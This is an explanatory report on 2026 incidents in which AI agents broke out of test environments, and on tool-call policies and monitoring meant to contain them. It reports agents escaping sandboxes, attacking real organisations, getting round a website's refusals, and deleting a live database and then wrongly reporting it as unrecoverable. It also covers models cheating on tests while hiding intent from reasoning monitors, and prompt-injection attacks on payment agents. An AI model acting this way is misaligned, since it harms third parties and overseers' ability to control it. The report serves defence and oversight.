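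OpenAI also thinks the agents learned to seek each other out. It trains some models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised a substitute during training and earned rewards for it. Once the board existed, agents adopted goals from one another without checking who had set them.

OpenAI also lists among its own failures that it had not extended its product safeguards to these tests or run the monitors that read models' reasoning on them. The agents also used previously unknown flaws in the package server. OpenAI now says that it should have responded faster to the early signals, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

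### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and in September it added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic had again switched off the cybersecurity safeguards for the test.

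Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

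The internal research model stopped on its own when it identified the systems as real. This seems to have been partly luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic found all four incidents only by searching old transcripts; no alarm had flagged them. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

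Anthropic then tested which of its safeguards would have worked. The cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, so a text filter can be very good at catching an obvious attack. The classifiers that check actions in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. A monitor that relies on the model's own explanation can therefore repeat the model's mistake.

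Not every case resulted from a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners.

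### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. Nobody had asked it to attack anything. It visited a website where researchers can get aggregate statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the site refused some of the agent's requests and that the agent found a way around the refusals.

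The agent reached non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australian officials say it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened any patient records, and the government called the effect relatively minor. A filter on the request would have been checking a harmless question about public spending, because the warning sign came later, when the agent kept trying after a website blocked it.

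There is no public sign that anyone noticed at the time. OpenAI found the episode on 11 August while reviewing past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for vulnerability reports. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI told journalists it had spent the intervening month validating the facts. The government is now examining whether anyone broke the law.

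The Medicare agent was part of a test, but its task was one a customer might well set. The case is therefore better evidence about everyday risk than a hacking exercise, even though the damage was smaller.

### Harm in ordinary use

A year earlier, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin reported that the agent, despite instructions to make no changes, deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

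The agent could reach the live database because Replit had not separated it from the copy used for development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate the two automatically. A text filter would have received a type of database command that programmers run every day. Lemkin was working with the agent and soon noticed the loss, so this mistake came to light much faster than the ones in the laboratories' tests.

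Smaller harms can fall on people who have never dealt with the agent. A gym-booking agent removed another customer from a waiting list. A filter that looks for dangerous language would not detect the difference between cancelling a stranger's place and cancelling the user's own, but a booking system could by checking whose place it was.

### Did access controls fail, or did training?

Many security specialists see these cases as familiar failures of access and monitoring. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents used known methods with new speed and autonomy, and recommends least privilege, credentials that expire quickly and closer monitoring of the accounts that software uses. Anthropic agrees in part, and believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned.

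That argument is weaker for the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's partner had left internet access open by mistake, whereas OpenAI had built a barrier and its agents got through it twice. Better isolation would have helped, and so would stopping the run on 27 June. But an agent that searches for unknown flaws in its containment is much harder to restrict with access controls than one that stays within its task.

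The other view is that training had produced models that would do almost anything to finish a task. OpenAI has direct evidence for this, because it found cases in which training had rewarded the behaviour. Anthropic later took a similar view of its own models. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that interpretation and blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

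Anthropic reached this conclusion by rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked authorisation. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training data, so the evidence that training caused the behaviour is less complete than in OpenAI's case.

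One of OpenAI's experiments doesn't fit either view neatly. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt from its public products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary tests. The training was the same, so the disposition was not fixed, and OpenAI had added no extra restrictions, as far as its description shows. The different instructions and surrounding software accounted for much of the drop. This is encouraging for ordinary products and a reason not to assume they would behave as the models did in July.

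An agent's access determined how much damage it could do, and its training affected how hard it tried. The Medicare case suggests that a developer needs to deal with both, because no deployer can fix the access controls on every website its agent might visit.

### What incident counts can show

Public databases of AI incidents show that a kind of failure happens, but they are much less useful for working out how often. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare case alongside a phishing campaign in which people allegedly used AI to impersonate Australian government services, so its total combines unprompted actions by agents with deliberate crimes. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry covering break-ins at three organisations, and it is dated 1 September although they took place between April and July. Someone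 could count the Hugging Face attack as one incident, 700 agents or 17,600 actions.

The number of reports also depends on who is looking for incidents. Hugging Face detected the intruder in its own systems, while Anthropic started searching because of OpenAI's public disclosure. In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged not disclosing the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The cluster of reports between July and September 2026 may reflect more bad behaviour, more searching, or both.

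In OpenAI's account of the July events, "RubyGems" refers to the part of OpenAI's internal package server that handles Ruby packages. RubyGems is also the name of a public registry for software written in the language Ruby. The account is evidence that agents attacked the internal component, but not that they attacked the public registry.

The rate of incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It found three incidents comprising six runs, or one run in about 23,500. Its later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and brought the total to seven runs, or one in about 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because most of the added transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. Neither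 rate applies to a shop's refund agent, which has its safeguards on and has not been told to attack anyone.

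## How can limits be built into the tools an agent uses?

A deployer usually can't retrain the model behind its agent, but it can control what happens to the model's tool calls. In the GAP experiments, blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks even though the models kept attempting those calls. Suppose the shop from the refund example also uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, compares them with the shop's orders and proposes payments.

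### What a payment meets on its way to the bank

The shop first decides which tools the agent has. This agent needs to read invoices, look up orders and suppliers, and propose payments. It doesn't need to edit suppliers' bank details, so the shop leaves that tool out. Narrow tools are also easier to check. A call to a payment tool specifies a recipient and an amount, while a command line can do almost anything. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that refuses any call whose effects it can't determine. In one set of attacks, 13% of the calls it stopped were of this kind.

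Removing tools can block useful work as well as attacks if the software has to guess which tools each task needs. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a filter of this kind on simulated banking tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.5% to 11.8%, but the filter also removed tools the agent needed, so the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 79.2% to 58.3%.

The payment tool then has to show the bank a credential, such as a digital key. Agents often hold one credential for a whole session. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead issues a credential for each call. In its sample banking policy, a credential for sending money lasts 30 seconds, covers one payment and goes only to an agent that already has permission to check the balance. An agent can pass its credential to a helper agent, but the helper's version can't cover more payments or last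 longer than the original.

An agent with a valid credential can still send money to the wrong recipient, so a pre-execution check compares the tool call's arguments, such as the recipient and the amount, with the shop's policy. The check should take its facts from the shop's records, not from the model. The checkers built by Yu and colleagues and by Sankar and colleagues both ignore any claim in the model's output that the customer has agreed.

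Some payments will need a person's approval. How well people review them is a separate problem, but the software can ensure that an approval covers only what the person saw. Sankar and colleagues tie each approval to one exact action and let the agent use it only once. If the amount changes, the agent needs a new approval.

Isolation limits the damage when something goes wrong. The shop can open invoice attachments in a sandbox that has no connection to the bank, and keep the bank credential in separate software. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes giving each tool its own sandbox, with restricted keys and a list of network addresses it may contact. The paper gives no test results, and OpenAI's agents showed in July that a sandbox with a shared server can leak. The payment can't stay in a sandbox because it has to reach the bank.

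Finally, the shop can make payments easier to reverse, for example by scheduling them for the next morning so that staff have the evening to cancel a mistake. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, suggest that the service receiving a call should declare in advance whether the action can be undone. They count it as a failure if an agent takes an irreversible action when a reversible one would have worked, even if it had permission for both.

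### A policy for the payments agent

The shop's policy might read as follows, with invented figures:

1. The agent may read invoices, orders and supplier records, but may not change them.
2. It may pay an invoice only if the invoice matches an order and the shop has not already paid it.
3. It may send money only to the bank account in the supplier's record. Only the finance team may change that record, after phoning the supplier on a known number.
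4. It may pay each supplier up to £2,000 in any seven days. A payment that would exceed this total waits for the finance manager, whose approval covers one amount to one account, once.
5. Payments go out the next working morning. The software must send the finance team a list the evening before.
6. The software blocks any payment that these rules don't permit or that it can't check because a record is missing. If two rules give different results, the stricter one applies.

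On Monday the agent proposes paying £1,800 for cardboard boxes. The invoice matches an order, the account matches the supplier's record, and the shop hasn't paid this supplier in the past week. The software allows the payment, which goes out on Tuesday.

The agent also proposes paying a carpenter £6,500 for shelves. Everything matches, but the amount is over £2,000, so the software holds the payment until the finance manager approves it. If the agent then changed the amount to £6,900, the software would hold it again.

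On Wednesday an email arrives, apparently from the box supplier, requesting £900 for a second order and giving new bank details. The agent proposes paying the new account, but the software blocks the payment because the account doesn't match the record. The payment would also bring the week's total to £2,700, which by itself would only have put it on hold, but the stricter result applies. The finance manager can't approve the payment until someone has phoned the supplier. A simple limit of £2,000 per payment would have let it through.

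### How prompt injection misuses legitimate access

The Wednesday email could be an ordinary fraud, or it could contain planted instructions meant for the agent. The check works the same way for both, because it compares account numbers and doesn't judge the wording. This helps against prompt injection, which doesn't require a stolen password because the agent already has permission to pay suppliers. The planted text only has to change who gets the money. Security engineers call a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority a "confused deputy".

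Yu and colleagues traced a case like this in AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents use simulated banking, travel, office and chat tools while reading material containing planted instructions. A user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The file also contained an instruction to send money to a different account first, and the agent tried to send $50 there. The software blocked the payment because its policy allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or that appeared in the account's history.

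The same rule also blocked the genuine bill, because its account number appeared only in the file. The software could not distinguish the two payments. The shop's supplier records avoid this problem by providing a separate source for account numbers, but the shop then has to protect those records as carefully as the bank credential.

### Three ways to decide on a call

Many rule languages for access control can only permit or deny an action, but the shop's fifth rule creates a duty. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgenticRei that handles such duties. It reduces each call to a subject, an action and a resource, then looks for matching rules. Its rules can be permissions, prohibitions, obligations that follow from a permitted action, or dispensations that waive an obligation.

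In one example, a prohibition stops a payments agent from making high-value payments on its own. If the agent presents an approval from the company's treasury office, a permission with higher priority overrides the prohibition. The payment then creates an obligation to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days, unless the payee belongs to an exempt class. The software always records the obligation, but it can't guarantee that the agent will file the report.

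AgentBound, the system that Kaul and colleagues propose, never lets a permission override a prohibition. It collects verdicts from the agent's access rights, the owner's rules of behaviour and the receiving service's description of the action. Each verdict is permit, review or deny, in increasing order of strictness, and the final verdict is

*V* = max(*V*(access), *V*(owner), *V*(service)).

Suppose the refund agent's access rights allow refunds up to £500, and the shop's own rules require a manager to review anything over £200. The access rights allow a £300 refund, but the shop's rules require a review, so it goes to the manager. A £600 refund is denied because it exceeds the access rights, and the manager can't approve it.

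AgenticRei lets a designated authority lift a prohibition, but a wrongly assigned priority could cancel a prohibition by accident. AgentBound rules out that mistake, but the owner has to foresee each exception and write "review" instead of "deny".

Both systems judge a call after the model has read the invoice. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets the possible calls beforehand. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "read the invoice, find the account and amount, pay". A second model reads the invoice and extracts the values, but it has no tools that could send money. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

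Text planted in the invoice therefore can't add a second payment. It could still change the account number that the second model extracts, so CaMeL also needs rules about which values each tool call may use.

### How much they stop, and what they cost

Joshi and colleagues measured only the speed of AgenticRei, which takes less than 10 milliseconds per decision. Kaul and colleagues have published a plan for testing AgentBound but no results. The evidence on effectiveness comes from CaMeL and several newer systems.

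The table gives results for five of them. NOMOS, from Yu and colleagues, uses a model to turn a written policy into rules, which ordinary software then enforces. Yu and colleagues also tested Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes a new policy for each task. The CaMeL figures come from *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), which tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. The first five rows use AgentDojo, and the last uses a different benchmark.

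| System | Setting | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Banking | 46.5% | 0% | −8.3 points |
| Progent | Banking | 46.5% | 5.6% | −16.7 points |
| NOMOS | Workplace chat | 70.5% | 0% | −76.2 points |
| AgentCap | All four settings, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| CaMeL | All four settings, 15 open models | 16.7% | 0.1% | −34.5 points |
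| LeanGuard | Seven settings, read-only access | 57.9% | 5.9% | −40.6 points |

How much legitimate work NOMOS blocks depends mostly on the kind of task. In the banking setting, users usually named the recipient or had paid them before, so the rule about known recipients blocked little legitimate work. With only 16 banking tasks, the loss of 8.3 points could be chance. In the chat setting, users often asked for things like a summary of an article that a colleague had posted. To do this, the agent had to follow a link it had found by reading. An attacker would want it to do the same thing, and the rule blocked both.

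LeanGuard's large loss came from tasks that required changes, which failed because Sankar and colleagues gave the agents no permission to change anything. In the telecom setting, where few ordinary tasks required changes, task success stayed at 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

A score of zero can also mean less than it appears to. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that LeanGuard's rules forbid, and guarded agents made none. But any working checker would score zero here, because the rules it enforced also decided which calls counted as forbidden. An AI judge that checked conversations against the full written policy flagged 9.7% without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard set to tell the agent which rule it had broken. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes.

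Yu and colleagues used a stronger measure, a separate set of rules written by hand. On airline tasks, the share of record-changing calls that broke these rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6%.

The benefit on these benchmarks is smaller for the strongest models. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added protection and that Claude Fable 5 gave in to 1.5% of them, compared with 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1. On a separate set of business tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by 13.4 points for the two stronger models and by 21.6 points on average across all five models. By these figures alone, a deployer with a strong model would give up many successful tasks to stop very few attacks.

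But a fixed benchmark doesn't include attackers who adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large red-teaming exercise in which such attacks sometimes succeeded against every leading model tested. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a test in which the test software inserted the attacker's call itself, so the result didn't depend on the model's resistance. The limits on tools stopped most of these attacks, but 18 succeeded across 609 combinations of task and attack.

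An easier option is to put the policy in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that this helped only modestly. The paper's separate checker reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%.

Even a perfect check on tool calls does not block harmful replies. In LeanGuard's customer-service and travel tests, attacks whose harm lay in the reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guard and 41.0% of runs without it.

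### When every step is allowed

A teenager whose bank card has a limit of £50 per purchase can still spend £500 in an afternoon by making ten purchases. A check on each purchase would approve all ten. In general, a limit of *L* per call allows up to *nL* over *n* calls. To cap the total at *B*, the software has to keep a running sum *S* and allow a new payment *a* only if

*S* + *a* ≤ *B*.

NOMOS's banking rules had no running total. In one run with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the user had only asked a question, but planted instructions led the agent to make four payments of $10,000 to someone already in the account's history. Each payment satisfied the rules. The agent sent money to known payees on planted instructions in 11 of 140 attacked runs. The benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks because the money never reached the attacker, so the zeros for banking in the table leave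 out these unwanted payments.

The running sum must also include payments still in progress. If the agent proposes two payments of £1,500 to one supplier at the same time, and the software counts only completed payments, it will allow both despite a £2,000 limit. LeanGuard records each call before sending it and keeps the record if the result is unclear. This also prevents a network error from leading to a second payment when the agent may make only one.

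Rules can also refer to the order of events. LeanGuard can require that something happened immediately before a call, that it happened at some earlier point, or that a condition has held since it happened. A shop could use this to make the agent read an order before cancelling it. About a quarter of the calls LeanGuard stopped in the customer-service tests came too early, often because the agent had not yet confirmed who the customer was.

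Other harmful sequences combine different tools, as in the earlier case of a customer's record emailed to a stranger. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao designed policies that can forbid an agent from holding a dangerous pair of permissions in the same session. A separate program checks every pair before the agent goes into service. Their banking policy has 11 permissions and forbids nine of the 55 possible pairs. The same permissions make 165 groups of three, so checking larger combinations quickly becomes harder.

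A list of forbidden combinations covers only those that somebody thought of. In the *Bounded Agents* test, four of the 18 successful attacks got through because the policy omitted a dangerous pair. Forbidding too many combinations can also make a necessary action impossible. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used their program to check a customer-service policy and found that no agent could ever delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another ruled out.

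Permissions can also combine dangerously across several agents that each look safe alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) recommends looking for such combinations at the design stage. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how they can cause harm even when CaMeL protects every agent. In their example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. The database contained planted text, which the first two agents safely handled as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in those instructions as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

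One defense sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and tracks where the data came from. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. On business tasks, the separate channels lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

### Who writes the rules

The people who know what an agent's limits should be are rarely the people who program them. A company's finance manager knows how much the agent should be able to spend, and its bank knows which payments can be recalled. Someone has to turn that knowledge into conditions that software can test. Software can't apply the rule "don't pay suspicious invoices", but it can check whether the account number on an invoice matches the one on record for the supplier. Some of the rule's meaning is lost, since an inflated invoice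 from a real supplier might pass every check.

A written policy can lose much of its meaning when it is turned into code, as one of NOMOS's banking rules shows. The written policy prohibited any change that the user hadn't asked for. The software treated a payment as requested if the user had named the recipient or paid them before. For other changes, it mostly looked for words such as "update" in the user's messages. These tests can establish that the user wanted some change, but not which one, so the unwanted payments to known payees got through.

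A model can draft the rules, but its drafts need checking. One of NOMOS's drafts blocked every tool, including the two for proving identity, until the customer had proved their identity. Without automatic checks for such defects, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked. Another draft was meant to make the agent confirm that a phone bill was overdue before requesting payment, but it banned payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. The automatic checks missed this mistake. Yu and colleagues found it by replaying the rule on successful past conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

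Omissions are harder to spot than contradictions. Yu and colleagues cite a test in which models wrote rules for robots and similar agents in AgentSpec, an earlier rule language. The rules were right in 96% of the cases they flagged (precision), but they caught only 71% of the cases they should have (recall).

Letting the agent's own model write a policy for each task is riskier still, at least with small models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Progent's model-written policies let attacks through on 14 of 15 models and reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.4% to 43.8%. Progent's developers report much better results, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding under model-written policies and none under hand-written ones. Xu and colleagues' own system derives its rules from the tools' descriptions without using a model. It stopped all 13,935 attacks, but agents using it completed only 28.1%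 of ordinary tasks.

Some rules may be too vague to turn into fixed conditions. A second model could read the conversation and judge each call, but this is slow. When Yu and colleagues tried it on airline tasks, the average run took 74% longer than with fixed rules, and task success was about the same. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a compromise in which the slower model judges only the calls that a faster check has flagged.

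Someone also has to control later changes to the policy. Joshi and colleagues describe financial companies that introduce an agent cautiously and then raise its limits step by step, until it has far more authority than anyone formally approved. AgenticRei makes the limit part of the policy, so the company can require authorisation to raise it and record who raised it. If the shop's finance manager could change the £2,000 limit alone, they might raise it during a busy week and remove most of the approvals.

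## What can continuous monitoring of agents catch?

Monitoring can catch some problems that fixed rules miss, because a reviewer may notice that something is wrong without having a rule for it. A spending limit, by contrast, stops only the payments that somebody thought to forbid. Three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to monitor agents as they work, log their actions and outcomes, and keep a way to halt them. But most monitoring examines actions after they happen, so its value depends on what is visible to the monitor and how quickly someone responds.

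### Four things to monitor

Suppose the shop's refund agent sends a £40 refund and gets no answer from the payment system. It tries again, the second attempt succeeds, and it emails the customer that £40 is on its way. But the first payment also went through, so the shop has paid £80. A monitor could look for the mistake in four places.

| What the monitor reads | What it finds here | What it can miss |
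|---|---|---|
| Final text | A polite email about a £40 refund | Anything the agent did but didn't mention |
| Written reasoning | A plan to retry after a failed attempt | Intentions the model doesn't write down, and facts it has wrong |
| Tool calls | Two refund calls, one without a reply | Whether a call took effect, and what it meant |
| Changes in outside systems | Two payments of £40 | Why they happened, and anything in systems the monitor can't read |

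The final text is the easiest part of an agent's output to read, but often the least informative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes tests in which AI "auditors" look for ways to make a model misbehave. Some models fabricated replacement records without telling the user, and others used somebody else's credentials to finish a task. A log of tool calls would contain the fabricated record, but a reviewer would need the original data to know it was false. The use of borrowed credentials might look like an ordinary login by their owner.

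Tool calls can also be hard to interpret. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that presses "submit" on a web page. The log records the click, but the click may start a formal procedure or change who can see a record.

The best evidence of what an agent did is usually in the system it changed, which the deployer often can't see. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only what reaches its own service. If a shop's agent sends a refund twice, for example, the shop's records show why the agent sent it and the bank's records show how many refunds left the account, so finding the duplicate requires both.

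Some harm isn't visible in any single action. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for years. A bias against some applicants might become visible only when someone compares many decisions, perhaps across several companies. Live alerts do little to detect such a bias, but analysing stored logs could reveal it.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this "chain of thought" can reveal intentions that their actions hide. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often stated openly that they planned to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack". In one case described in The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, a model that had to program a complex function instead wrote a line that returned "true", because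 the tests checked little else. OpenAI's monitor worked better when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions.

The same research found that when OpenAI penalised models for writing such thoughts, most of the cheating continued but the models stopped revealing their intent. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a run in training, and keeps the run in the training data. This removes one incentive to hide intent, but if the misbehaviour itself earned a reward, training will still reinforce it unless OpenAI also fixes the task.

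Those experiments used models from early 2025, and newer models' reasoning may reveal less. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a substantial decrease in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the model sincerely believes something false, as when Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation. A deployer should treat written reasoning as a source of early warnings and check it against tool calls and system records.

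### What OpenAI now monitors

OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring since the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system that covers all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and every reinforcement learning (training by reward) run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* adds that OpenAI monitors most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By 18 November, monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the system as it stood in July, before OpenAI finished expanding it.

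NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the four layers of the system. The layer that uses the least compute consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check the numbers a model computes internally for worrying patterns. Next, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent reads the longer history and can run code to test the evidence. For sensitive work, the last layer compares the transcript with network logs and other system records before deciding whether to alert a person.

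OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they pass. The chance that this sample includes at least one of *n* missed cases is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

If the probes always miss a kind of misbehaviour, it would have to occur 14 times to have an even chance of appearing in the review sample at least once, and 45 times to have a 90% chance. The sample is therefore useful for finding recurring problems but likely to miss a single disaster. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic go to the reviewer without passing through the probes.

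The layers save computing power, a substantial expense when other models must check every agent. OpenAI also accepted delays to its main work. In August, it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring. The quality of the monitoring model matters too. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, though OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol.

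### Why false alarms are so common

Most agent runs are harmless, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct.

A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones, which a small team could investigate. These invented figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo warn that this assumption is often wrong, because a checker may use the same model as the agent or rely on the same incomplete record. Two reviewers who read only the agent's transcript could both repeat its mistake, so OpenAI's comparison with network logs is valuable.

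### From an alert to a repair

In September a model in training used DNS, the system that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

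Other alerts can be delayed at several points. The AI reviewer reads frontier training runs and Codex sessions at the end of each turn, or when the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space, so a long turn can run for some time before it is read. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A high-priority alert typically reaches a person within 15 minutes of being raised. Even with 30-minute checks, if that person responds in three minutes, as in September, up to 48 minutes may have passed since the action. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could have made 576 more calls in that time.

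The delay can be much longer when nobody is on duty. OpenAI says that false alarms prevent it from running urgent alerts around the clock for every kind of work. Only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at night. Alerts for most other activity run during office hours, and those for internal Codex traffic are off. An alert at 6 p.m. on Friday could wait 63 hours, until someone starts work at 9 a.m. on Monday.

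Automatic interruption would shorten the wait. Some critical alerts already pause the affected work, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause it if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm would then waste some computing time. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a training run, but it would be worse for an agent halfway through a customer's bank transfer.

A person who receives an alert can also make the wrong decision, as in June, when OpenAI's staff let the run continue. Stopping one agent may not be enough. Chan and colleagues note that an agent can start helper agents, and that there is no reliable way to tell when it has. The responder may also need to revoke the credentials the agents share.

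How much can be repaired depends on what has already left the system. The shop can ask the customer to return the second £40. But as Shi and DiFranzo observe, restoring a file doesn't withdraw a release that others have downloaded, and cancelling a call doesn't delete copied data.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitors after learning how the attack had gone, and a replay can't test how staff would have responded. The October post gives no overall detection rates.

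### What an action log has to contain

After an alert, a reviewer has to reconstruct what happened, and a list of tool calls is seldom enough. Shi and DiFranzo recommend a record that connects the original request, the permission, the policy, the call, the data it touched and any later check. For the carpenter's £6,500 payment, the shop's log might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The finance manager, on Monday at 14:10, for one payment of this amount to this account |
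| Under which rule? | Payments above £2,000 in seven days need approval; current version of the policy |
| Which agent acted? | The shop's payments agent, with the versions of its model and harness |
| With which credential? | The reference number of a key that allows one payment |
| What did it do? | One call to the payment tool, with the account and the amount |
| What changed? | £6,500 left the account on Tuesday morning; the bank's reference number |

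The last entry should come from the bank, because the agent may be wrong about whether a payment went through. The log needs only a reference number for the credential, since anyone who read a working key there could use it.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also proposes recording the agent's goals, limits and settings at the start, then the information and reasoning behind each decision, and every human approval and override. These records would help an investigator work out whether the agent misread the policy or the manager approved a bad payment. The paper illustrates the design with an email agent but doesn't test it.

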